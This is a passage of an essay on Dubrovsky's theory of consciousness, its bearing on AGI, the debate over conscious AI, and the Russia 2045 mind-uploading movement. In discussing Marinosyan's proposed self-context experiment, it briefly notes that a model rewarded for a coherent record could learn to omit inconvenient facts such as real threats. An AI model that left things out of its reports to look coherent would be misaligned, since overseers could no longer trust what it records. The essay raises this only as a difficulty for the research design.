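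Dubrovsky most wants engineers to copy a structure that unites *other-mapping* and *self-mapping*. When I see a tree, my experience represents the tree and also represents itself as mine, though I rarely notice the second part. In depersonalisation, a psychiatric disturbance, people feel that their sensations or thoughts are not their own, and may panic. Dubrovsky points out that this can also disturb how they perceive outside objects and their own bodies, which he takes as evidence that the two kinds of mapping depend on each other.

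On a larger scale, Dubrovsky describes experience as a changing relation between "I" and "not-I". The "not-I" can be an external object, my body, another person, a group I belong to or reject, or something as large as God or nature. It can also be myself. If I examine my bad temper, it moves from the "I" side to the "not-I" side and becomes something I can assess and perhaps change. When I adopt a friend's values, they move from "not-I" to "I". Dubrovsky thinks people learn from society and regulate themselves through such shifts.

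Memory also works differently in conscious thought than in a conventional computer, which keeps stored data apart from the processor. Thoughts slip out of awareness and come back through association, while settled beliefs, habits and skills influence what comes to mind next. Dubrovsky thinks this arrangement deserves study because it selects what matters in a given context.

In a companion article, *The Importance of Neuroscientific Research of Consciousness for the Development of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dubrovsky looks for the same structures in the brain. He writes that mirror neurons prepare a possible movement while a person watches someone else make it. He suggests that a robot's perception might likewise combine an object, an action to perform on it and an understanding of that action, which could help the robot learn by imitation. He also draws on the neuroscientist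 Antonio Damasio, whose account of the self starts with bodily sensations, adds the feeling of being affected by an object, and ends with a self that has memories and plans. A robot given only memories and plans would lack the sensations and feeling that Damasio says come first.

Dubrovsky illustrates what is missing with an intelligent robot. It has a well-defined way of representing its surroundings, and mechanisms that check whether its hardware and software are working properly. But he says the two are effectively separate, and that neither continually adjusts the other.

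Suppose such a robot carries boxes around a warehouse and one of its wheels is wearing down. Its cameras show it drifting left, so the navigation program keeps steering right. The fault monitor reports nothing because the motor's temperature and current are within limits. A person with a stone in one shoe would connect the crooked walk with the sore foot, stop, and perhaps avoid gravel afterwards. The kind of robot Dubrovsky wants would treat the drift as possible evidence of a wheel fault, test the wheel on a smooth stretch of floor, and allow for the fault when it next judged a distance.

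The example identifies a real design problem, but engineers can solve it without studying experience. Control programs can estimate a machine's position and the errors of its own sensors together, using each estimate to correct the other. Dubrovsky's statement that robots have no such continuous self-mapping is therefore too broad. Robots in 2021 did lack the human range of self-mapping, since a person can scrutinize a limp, an argument or a career in the same way.

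Some of his other claims about what AGI needs go further than his examples justify. He says an agent must distinguish physical from informational causes, and that this requires solving the hard problem. Yet a voice assistant can follow the same instruction from a child and from an adult with a cold, although the sounds differ, and its designers did not have to explain consciousness first. Dubrovsky also recommends studying how the body manages 100,000 kilometres of blood vessels under changing conditions, which may well be useful, but the body does this unconsciously.

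### How AI became general

The 2021 article repeats the Sberbank book's account of what AI then lacked. Existing systems worked on a limited set of tasks and could not teach themselves to cope with really new conditions. Critics used to say that a computer programmed for a thousand tasks could not learn the thousand-and-first by itself. The systems needed a human operator to set goals and choose how they ran, and they were separate tools for vision, language or data analysis.

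Much of this no longer holds in late 2026. A single model can interpret pictures, write software and prove theorems, and it can often handle an unfamiliar task from a description. Agents built on such models choose their own intermediate steps in long tasks, though people usually still set the overall goal. Dubrovsky had written that an AGI would not need to solve every kind of human problem; for example, it would not need to explain dark energy. *Unconscious by default* (Fleming, 2026) describes "staggering advances in mathematics" within a few weeks.

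Developers mostly built today's AI without following the approach Dubrovsky proposed. Marinosyan points out that the largest advance in producing human-like text came from the transformer, a network that passes information forward through its layers and has no explicit feedback loops. Nobody designed it from an analysis of "I" and "not-I", and its makers generally don't try to build a separate part for awareness. The specialists who told Dubrovsky that existing methods could be improved had the stronger case.

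Even so, current agents have features that partly match what he recommended. An agent writing software runs its program, reads the error message and changes its plan. The text it works from contains both what it has found in the files and what it has already tried, so a discovery about the files can change how it assesses its own work. Such an agent comes much closer to joined mapping than the warehouse robot did. But the text records only the agent's actions and stated reasons, not the calculations that produced them.

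The counterpart of "I" and "not-I" is weaker. A model can criticise its own draft, making its output an object of scrutiny, but it can do the same with a stranger's draft and may need a label in the text to distinguish the two. Memory is a closer match. A network's learned weights both store information and take part in processing, although the chips still fetch those weights from separate memory. The transformer's attention mechanism also selects earlier material according to its relevance. However, an agent usually records what it learns during a job in written notes, without changing its weights, whereas a person's experience can gradually become a habit.

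If these counterparts are too slight to count as the structures Dubrovsky described, generality did not require those structures. If they do count, he was right that a capable agent has to keep track of itself as well as the world, but engineers learned this by building agents that failed when they lost track of what they were doing. An agent that works for hours needs a record of what it has already done, whether or not it feels anything. The resemblance therefore gives some support to his list of useful functions and almost none to his explanation of experience.

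Current systems might improve if their self-monitoring were deeper and more continuous. Researchers would have to compare systems that differ only in that respect to find out.

### Proposals for language models

Tanyushina thinks the theory could eventually help explain how AGI relates to consciousness. She compares Efimov's "techno-umwelt", the world as a machine perceives it, with the "world models" proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are internal representations that let a system predict the effects of its actions. Dubrovsky, Efimov and their co-author F. M. Matveev also propose a layer of interpreters to translate experience from one domain into the terms of another. These ideas all concern what a machine can do, and Tanyushina finds no reliable reason to think that a world model requires consciousness or would produce it.

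Tanyushina's main objection is to information causation. If only the information that the brain has recoded into an experience can act as a cause, Dubrovsky must explain why other information cannot. If other information can already control an organism, it is unclear what experience adds. This question is decisive for AGI because a designer needs to know whether a machine would lose anything by lacking experience. Tanyushina concludes that the theory cannot yet provide an answer.

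Marinosyan tries to make the theory testable. He writes that language models show complex "thinking" but that there are no convincing grounds for calling them conscious, whereas biologists usually suppose that consciousness evolved before complex thinking. He proposes two experiments to separate the conditions for thinking from those for experience, but he has not run either.

One design gives a language model a "self-context", a store of information that the model itself maintains. The store contains readings from internal sensors and the model's notes on its goals and conclusions. The model runs continuously, even when nobody asks it anything. Before attempting a task, it predicts whether it will succeed, and it learns from the error in that prediction. Training rewards it for keeping the self-context coherent and for reaching the goals recorded there. Marinosyan regards this as an analogue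 of Dubrovsky's Ego-system because the model would use information about its own information to control itself.

A sentence such as "I am aware that I am thinking" would prove little, because models learn such sentences from people. Marinosyan proposes looking for a systematic gap between what the model receives and what it records. For instance, it might keep leaving a real threat out of its notes, or organise its behaviour around an object that doesn't exist. He thinks such "phantom" representations could be early signs of something mental. They could also be ordinary errors, since language models already invent facts, and a model rewarded for a coherent record can learn to omit whatever makes it less coherent. The experiment would need a way to distinguish repression from such errors.

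The other design separates thought from words. A core would calculate with continuous quantities, and the system would use language only when its less demanding, specialised parts failed. Marinosyan compares this to a driver who steers automatically until another car swerves, and then begins to talk the problem through. The comparison fits the difference between habit and deliberation, but the driver still sees the road while steering automatically. If the wordless core represents unconscious processing, the design leaves out most of what Dubrovsky means by subjective reality, which he extends to animals without language.

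Marinosyan says he would have to revise his premises if a system built for efficient self-control developed no analogues of human psychological or psychopathological states. He accepts that developing them wouldn't settle whether the system feels anything, and he does not claim to solve the hard problem.

### The case against conscious AI

Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) were much more sceptical in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature* in October 2026. They hold that language models mimic thought and feeling very skilfully, but that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *TechInsider* that they identify consciousness as what disappears in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, and think AI is unlikely to acquire it on its present path.

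Dubrovsky could agree with much of this. His 2021 article uses the same examples, deep sleep and anaesthesia, to mark the limits of subjective reality. He also advises engineers to pursue general intelligence without waiting for machines that feel, which makes sense only if general intelligence is possible, to some extent, without feeling.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, as Marinosyan describes it, ties consciousness to the actual causal structure of a physical system, not to the functions it performs. Two machines could then do exactly the same things while only one of them was conscious. Dubrovsky's isofunctionalism does not allow this once all the relevant functions are in place. Comparing the machines' behaviour could not decide between the two views, because both predict the same behaviour.

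Gubailovsky mentions that Richard Dawkins and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, have allowed that AI may already be conscious. Fleming doubts categorical claims that AI is or isn't conscious, and suspects that they are often proxies for moral attitudes to AI. He would prefer a psychology of machines that studies their abilities in computational terms. That would suit the practical half of Dubrovsky's programme, which concerns what self-monitoring does for a system and can proceed without settling whether the system feels anything.

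### Ethics and risk

Dubrovsky's 2021 article says that the ethical problems of AI have become especially pressing and deserve a thorough study of their own. It adds that an AGI should consider whether a solution meets ethical norms and social criteria, as well as whether it works. The article does not say whose norms these should be or propose any regulation, although it was supported by a grant for research on criteria for evaluating AI innovations.

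There he stresses the risk that Russia will fall behind. He writes that the country lags well behind its main competitors, that catching up along established lines is pointless, and that its economy and security depend on a breakthrough. At the 2019 round table he complained that the Academy of Sciences and the country's leaders did not seem fully aware of how much depended on consciousness research. This is an argument for moving quickly, and it doesn't address what developers should do if a promising design looks dangerous.

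His theory raises an ethical problem, because a machine with subjective reality might be able to suffer. Marinosyan grants that there are reasonable ethical objections to experiments on artificial consciousness and calls for particular caution, but notes that such research is already under way. According to Gubailovsky, Seth and colleagues warn instead that talk of AI rights draws attention and resources away from beings that undoubtedly feel. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Noema, 2026), Seth adds that people who grant rights to AI may be unable to switch it off, even when it acts against their interests.

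Copying the functions of consciousness without the feeling would avoid creating a machine that suffers, provided the copies really don't feel. Dubrovsky gives no test for whether they do. If he is right that a full set of human functions brings experience with it, engineers who followed his advice and copied enough functions would eventually build something that could suffer, and they might not know when they had done it.

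## Cybernetic immortality and the Russia 2045 movement

By 2012 Dubrovsky was a supporter of Russia 2045 and was publicly defending its goal of *cybernetic immortality*, which means continuing a person's life by reproducing their mind on a non-biological carrier. Although a machine can do useful work without feeling anything, a copy that felt nothing would be of no use to someone who hoped to live on in it.

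### Itskov's timetable

Dmitry Itskov, an entrepreneur with Russian internet businesses, founded Russia 2045 in February 2011. Dubrovsky counted more than 15,000 supporters the following year. The movement's central project, "Avatar", had a series of dates, which the blogger Socrates (2012), in *2045*, published from its new video manifesto:

| Due | Planned stage |
|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | A robotic copy of a human, controlled by thought, becomes "as popular as a car" |
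| 2020–2025 | A life-support system keeps a brain alive, and surgeons move the brain into an artificial body |
| 2025 | Robot bodies send their operators sensations from all five senses |
| 2030–2035 | A huge project to reverse-engineer the brain brings science close to understanding consciousness |
| 2035 | Someone first succeeds in transferring a personality to another carrier |
| 2040–2050 | Bodies made of tiny robots take any shape |

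The organisers also expected flying cars by 2020 and, by mid-century, people who would find war unacceptable.

Itskov promoted the plan at two congresses called Global Future 2045. The first met in Moscow in February 2012 and closed with a round table that considered a resolution on immortality, according to *On the February 17-20, 2012, International Congress "Global Future 2045" was held*. The second met at Lincoln Center in New York in June 2013. It cost $3 million, including payments to speakers, and MIT Technology Review (2013) wrote that it lived up to such gatherings' reputation as a "nerd religion".

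Not all the New York speakers shared Itskov's confidence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saw no theoretical objection to copying a mind. But according to The Moscow Times' *Tycoon wants to move mind to machine* (2013), Lazar Puhalo, a retired Orthodox archbishop, said that much of the plan couldn't be done. Others showed work that already existed. Nigel Ackland, for example, who had lost an arm in an accident, tied his shoelaces with a prosthetic hand.

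Dubrovsky spoke at GF2045 in New York in 2013 on human nature, the "anthropological crises" and the global future. In *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, Koene, the movement's science director, introduces him by his post at the Institute of Philosophy rather than by any role in the movement. Dubrovsky seems to have been an academic ally who supplied the movement with arguments and respectable partners. *Global Future 2045* (2013), the institute's announcement of a conference in Krasnoyarsk that October, lists the movement as an organiser alongside two bodies he belonged to, the institute itself and the Academy's council on AI methodology.

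Dubrovsky was also the movement's most active Russian editor. *Transhumanism on a possibility of real immortality* (Gubanov and Cheremnykh, 2024) cites a 2013 volume, *Global Future 2045*, which he edited and to which he contributed a chapter on human nature, the crisis and immortality. He and S. M. Klimova then edited the papers of a conference held in Belgorod in April 2013.

### A crisis with biological roots

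In *The Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis*, a 2012 article in *Chelovek*, Dubrovsky explained why he supported the movement. By *anthropological crisis* he means the loss of real meaning in people's lives and the self-destructive behaviour behind civilisation's global problems. His main example is ecological. He writes that humanity uses up in nine months what the Earth produces in a year, and continues to do so even though it knows this leads to ruin.

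Dubrovsky blames a "fundamental asymmetry" in which people put enormous effort into understanding and changing the outside world, but very little into understanding and changing themselves. Animals also direct their activity outwards, but their needs stay the same. Human needs keep growing, so people produce more in order to consume more, and consume more in order to produce more. He compares humanity to a tumour that kills the body it feeds on. Since he finds the asymmetry in every people and every period, he concludes that its cause is genetic. Elsewhere he also blames egoism and aggression.

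Dubrovsky sees two ways out before a turning point he expects around mid-century. One is to alter the human genome, which he thinks might set off uncontrollable mutations. The other is to give minds a non-biological carrier. He prefers the second because engineers can test digital models fairly safely and because the converging technologies are already developing in that direction. He also thinks that artificial people could consume information in place of much of the matter and energy humans use now, and that their minds could survive a cosmic disaster that wiped out life on Earth.

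The fact that a behaviour is found everywhere is weak evidence that it is genetic. People everywhere have also had to find food and compete with their neighbours, and shared circumstances can produce shared behaviour. Consumption has risen enormously in two centuries, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Dubrovsky could reply that genes create the desire to consume and industry only satisfies it. That is plausible, but it would make it reasonable to intervene through taxes, laws and habits, whereas he calls the biological programme the main obstacle and says it is unshakeably rooted in us. Here he comes close to giving genes the decisive role he denied them in the dispute with Ilyenkov.

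The promised saving in resources is also doubtful. Computers need electricity and metal, and a population in which no one dies keeps growing unless people stop having children. Gubanov and Cheremnykh respond to the worry about overpopulation by proposing to send people into space.

### Bolonkin's electronic man

Dubrovsky made the case for cybernetic immortality in *Cybernetic Immortality: Fantasy or Scientific Problem?*, an essay in the newspaper *Vzglyad* that Demin (2014) dates to 25 October 2012. He compares immortality with space flight when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket theorist, first worked on it, since both were remote goals but problems for science. He argues that a non-biological system could in principle reproduce everything a brain does, including its mental life, because different materials can perform the same functions and carry the same information. He also points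 to practical progress, such as an artificial heart and a brain implant that lets a paralysed person steer a wheelchair.

These devices make the goal look less fantastic, but they replace only a pump and a set of controls, and the person using them still has their own brain. Dubrovsky knows this, and in the most careful part of the essay he criticizes someone on his own side.

In 1998 Alexander Bolonkin told the newspaper *Izvestia* that computers would soon outdo the brain. He expected that by 2020 people could then copy all the information in their neurons onto a chip and become immortal. The resulting "electronic man" would need no air or food and could travel through space at the speed of light.

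Dubrovsky objects that nobody knows how to copy all the information in a brain, or even what "all" would include, since the brain organises information at many levels. His deeper objection is that even a complete copy would be only a record, without subjective reality. Someone could print the same information as a book, make thousands of copies or beam it into space without creating a thinking, self-aware being.

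Dubrovsky says that to create a person, engineers would have to reproduce the Ego-system, the part of the brain that makes someone a particular self. They would have to work out how it organises itself and rebuild this structure in a suitable material, which nobody has yet found or created. He thinks the new version could be simpler than the brain, because living things achieve reliability through enormous redundancy. After a stroke, for example, other parts of the brain may take over lost functions.

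The objection is right about stored data, but it doesn't clearly refute Bolonkin, whose electronic man travels and takes on new bodies, and so is presumably more than data on a chip. If a chip ran all the relevant processes, Dubrovsky's own principles would imply that it was conscious. The two men then differ mainly over what engineers must copy and how hard that would be. Dubrovsky also still needs Bolonkin's information, because an Ego-system that worked perfectly but lacked my memories and habits would be someone else.

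### Two Ninas

Suppose that Nina, a retired teacher, is dying. Engineers record her Ego-system in full detail, and after her death they start two copies of it in artificial bodies, one in Moscow and one in Vladivostok. If all of Dubrovsky's assumptions hold, both copies are conscious, remember Nina's first day in a classroom, and answer to her name.

An hour later the Moscow copy burns her hand, and the Vladivostok copy feels nothing. They are two people, so they cannot both be Nina, because then they would be the same person as each other. Nothing in how the engineers made them gives a reason to identify only one of them with Nina. A working copy of Nina's Ego-system is therefore not enough to make someone Nina.

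Now suppose the engineers start only the Moscow copy. She has the same memories and experiences as before. If she is Nina this time, then Nina's survival depends on whether somebody also started the Vladivostok copy.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) discusses a similar case in which the original, BioDave, is still alive alongside his digital copy, DigiDave. Some philosophers accept that the switch matters, because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. A pessimist would say that Nina died and one or two very similar women came into existence. Another answer, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Nina is not strictly identical to either copy but has the relation to both that matters in survival. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. He leans towards optimism, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to let anyone destroy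 his brain to make a copy.

Dubrovsky's theory does not settle which of these answers is right. He says that subjective reality always belongs to a particular "I" with its own identity and history, but both Ninas would claim the same history. The invariance of information adds to the problem, since information that can have many carriers can have two at once. He lists the re-embodiment of personality among the difficult problems for the period after the technology works, but Nina would need an answer before she agreed to the procedure. So even if every premise about consciousness is true, the argument shows only that a mind like hers would exist, and she would need a separate theory of identity to conclude that she would survive.

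Gradual replacement offers Nina a better chance of surviving. Chalmers imagines engineers replacing 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months the brain is wholly artificial, yet it never seems right to say that one person ended and another began. He also doubts that experience would vanish during the process, because the person would keep behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. Dubrovsky expects a transitional stage that combines biological and artificial parts, which might suit this approach. But Chalmers's argument covers only exact functional substitutes, and Dubrovsky hopes for something simpler than the brain, so the more the engineers simplified, the less the argument would help Nina.

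The psychologist Alexander Poddiakov doubts that copying a mind could work at all. In *Do We Copy the Mind?* (2013), he asks whether a recorded mind could be stored unused, like a computer file, or would have to keep running at a low level. If it had to run, it would change and soon differ from the original, which would also be changing. The person would have to keep making new recordings, and someone would have to decide what to do with the old ones, each of which would have become a slightly different person.

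Dubrovsky agrees that a stored record of a mind is not a person while it isn't running, but he notes that experience also stops in dreamless sleep and in a coma. People survive both, so a pause in experience does not obviously end a person's existence. Gradual change does not obviously do so either, since someone can be very different at 70 from how they were at 20.

Poddiakov also predicts that the complexity of minds will grow faster than the ability to copy them exactly. He gives no measurements to support this, and an exact copy may not be necessary if Dubrovsky is right about how much damage a brain can withstand.

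Poddiakov is more persuasive on ethics. He retells a story by Stanisław Lem in which a machine scans a traveller, builds a duplicate at the destination and is supposed to destroy the original. When it fails to do so, the operator politely asks the traveller to step back in. Poddiakov asks which parents would send their child this way and then coax the child back into the machine. Medvedev, a leading Russian transhumanist, had called such questions "rubbish" and expected people to copy themselves for a job and happily destroy the copies afterwards. On Dubrovsky's theory, every working copy has its own experiences, so destroying one would kill somebody.

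### Better values without a body

Dubrovsky expects immortality to improve people morally as well as preserve them. He calls the human being an obedient servant of the body. He says that biology gives us our basic values, and that a mind free from pain, disease, low urges and old age would "undoubtedly" have much higher ones.

Dubrovsky's own list of biologically determined values includes mother, father, children and love, alongside hunger and power. If losing the body weakens greed, it could weaken these as well. His colleague Vladislav Lektorsky, whom Demin quotes, draws that conclusion, arguing that an immortal being would not need compassion, courage or care for the old, and would lose the incentive to create. Demin answers that it is just as plausible to say that death robs life of meaning, and that a being who cannot age would still have limits to overcome. This is a fair reply to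 the claim that only death makes life worthwhile, but it doesn't show that an artificial person would be kind.

The plan also has an internal conflict. Envy and the wish to dominate do not obviously depend on a biological body, and a faithful copy of an ambitious, jealous man would be ambitious and jealous. Engineers could remove those traits, but the more they removed, the weaker the claim that he had survived. Dubrovsky later made the problem harder by drawing on Antonio Damasio, who explains the self as built up from bodily feeling.

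Itskov accepted that his plan would leave part of human experience behind and thought it worth the price. "We're always paying," he told reporters.

### Counted eternity

Andrei Voronin, who worked in the bioethics section of Dubrovsky's institute, criticized the movement in *Time and Eternity in the Project "Russia 2045"*. Voronin (2015) argues that eternity is a value that people attach to love, loyalty and the succession of generations, not a very large number of years. He thinks Itskov's movement treats this value as a quantity and mistakes maintaining the carrier of a mind for living a human life. In his view, people become persons by growing up in a culture, which no laboratory can reproduce, so the promised immortality would go to an avatar or a robot, not a human being.

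Voronin supports part of this with a book by Felix Mikhailov, Ilyenkov's ally in the quarrel of 1968. The old disagreement recurs here, since Voronin looks for the person in shared culture and Dubrovsky in individual experience. Dubrovsky's objection to Bolonkin already answers the charge of confusing a person with a carrier, because he insists that a carrier without subjective reality is not a person. A copied adult would also keep what they had learned from their culture. But Dubrovsky says little about how new people would grow up in a society where nobody makes way for them, and Voronin is right that schools, families and careers all depend on the stages of a finite life.

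Voronin also feared, with some reason, that irresponsible businessmen would sell immortality for profit. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) reported that Itskov had first hoped to run the project as a non-profit but now thought a business case would serve it better, and that early investors would get the technology first. This is hard to reconcile with Dubrovsky's diagnosis, which counts the race for profit among the symptoms.

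Voronin belonged to a wider circle of bioethicists around Pavel Tishchenko, who edited a series of workbooks on projects to redesign human beings. In the 2012 volume, *Man – NBIC Machine*, Boris Yudin contrasts a machine, which people design to carry out their will, with an organism, which lives independently of anyone's plans. He still thinks that comparing organisms to machines has helped biologists explain them. Dubrovsky's argument calls for caution here, because a successful comparison does not prove that two things are alike in every respect that matters. Dubrovsky could accept Yudin's contrast for ordinary machines, since he wants an artificial system that organises itself, but he would then have to explain why its makers should expect it to share their hopes for it.

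### The forecasts in 2026

In his essay, Dubrovsky saw grounds to hope that within 10 to 15 years neuroscience would make a breakthrough in understanding how the brain produces subjective reality. Counting from October 2012, that means between October 2022 and October 2027, so ten months remain. He did not say what would count as a breakthrough. Brain implants have improved, and some can now decode inner speech, but that does not explain experience. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether performing the right functions is enough to produce experience, a question Dubrovsky needed them to settle.

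The movement missed its targets for 2020 and 2025. Thought-controlled robot bodies were nowhere near as common as cars in 2020, and they still aren't. Most people who control devices with brain implants are severely paralysed patients in trials. Business travel collapsed in 2020 because of a pandemic, and people met by video call rather than through robot bodies. The organisers scheduled the first transfer of a living human brain into an artificial body for 2025 at the latest, but no surgeon has done it.

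Brain emulation is also far from the human scale. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what each cell does. The forecasts for the earlier stages have failed, but the transfer of a personality is not due until 2035.

More modest predictions from the New York congress were more accurate. Koene reported that Theodore Berger's memory implant, which imitates part of the hippocampus, would enter human trials within a few years. Tests followed in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

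Itskov was still defending the project in 2017, in an article he signed on behalf of a non-profit organisation called MIR 2045 ("World 2045"). He cites Dubrovsky's essay and attributes much of the opposition to cultural stereotypes and intellectual inertia. He mentions none of the dates from the 2012 timetable, although the first group was only three years away. It is unclear what the organisation has done since.

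The Russian debate about immortality has continued without Itskov's timetable. Gubanov and Cheremnykh still rely on the two principles that Dubrovsky used. Of the four kinds of immortal human they describe, they think the most likely are an improved biological body and an artificial body with a human brain. They think the transfer of consciousness, Itskov's goal for 2035, is less likely. Lektorsky (2025) renewed his case against transhumanism in *Humanism Against Transhumanism*, published in *Filosofskie nauki*.
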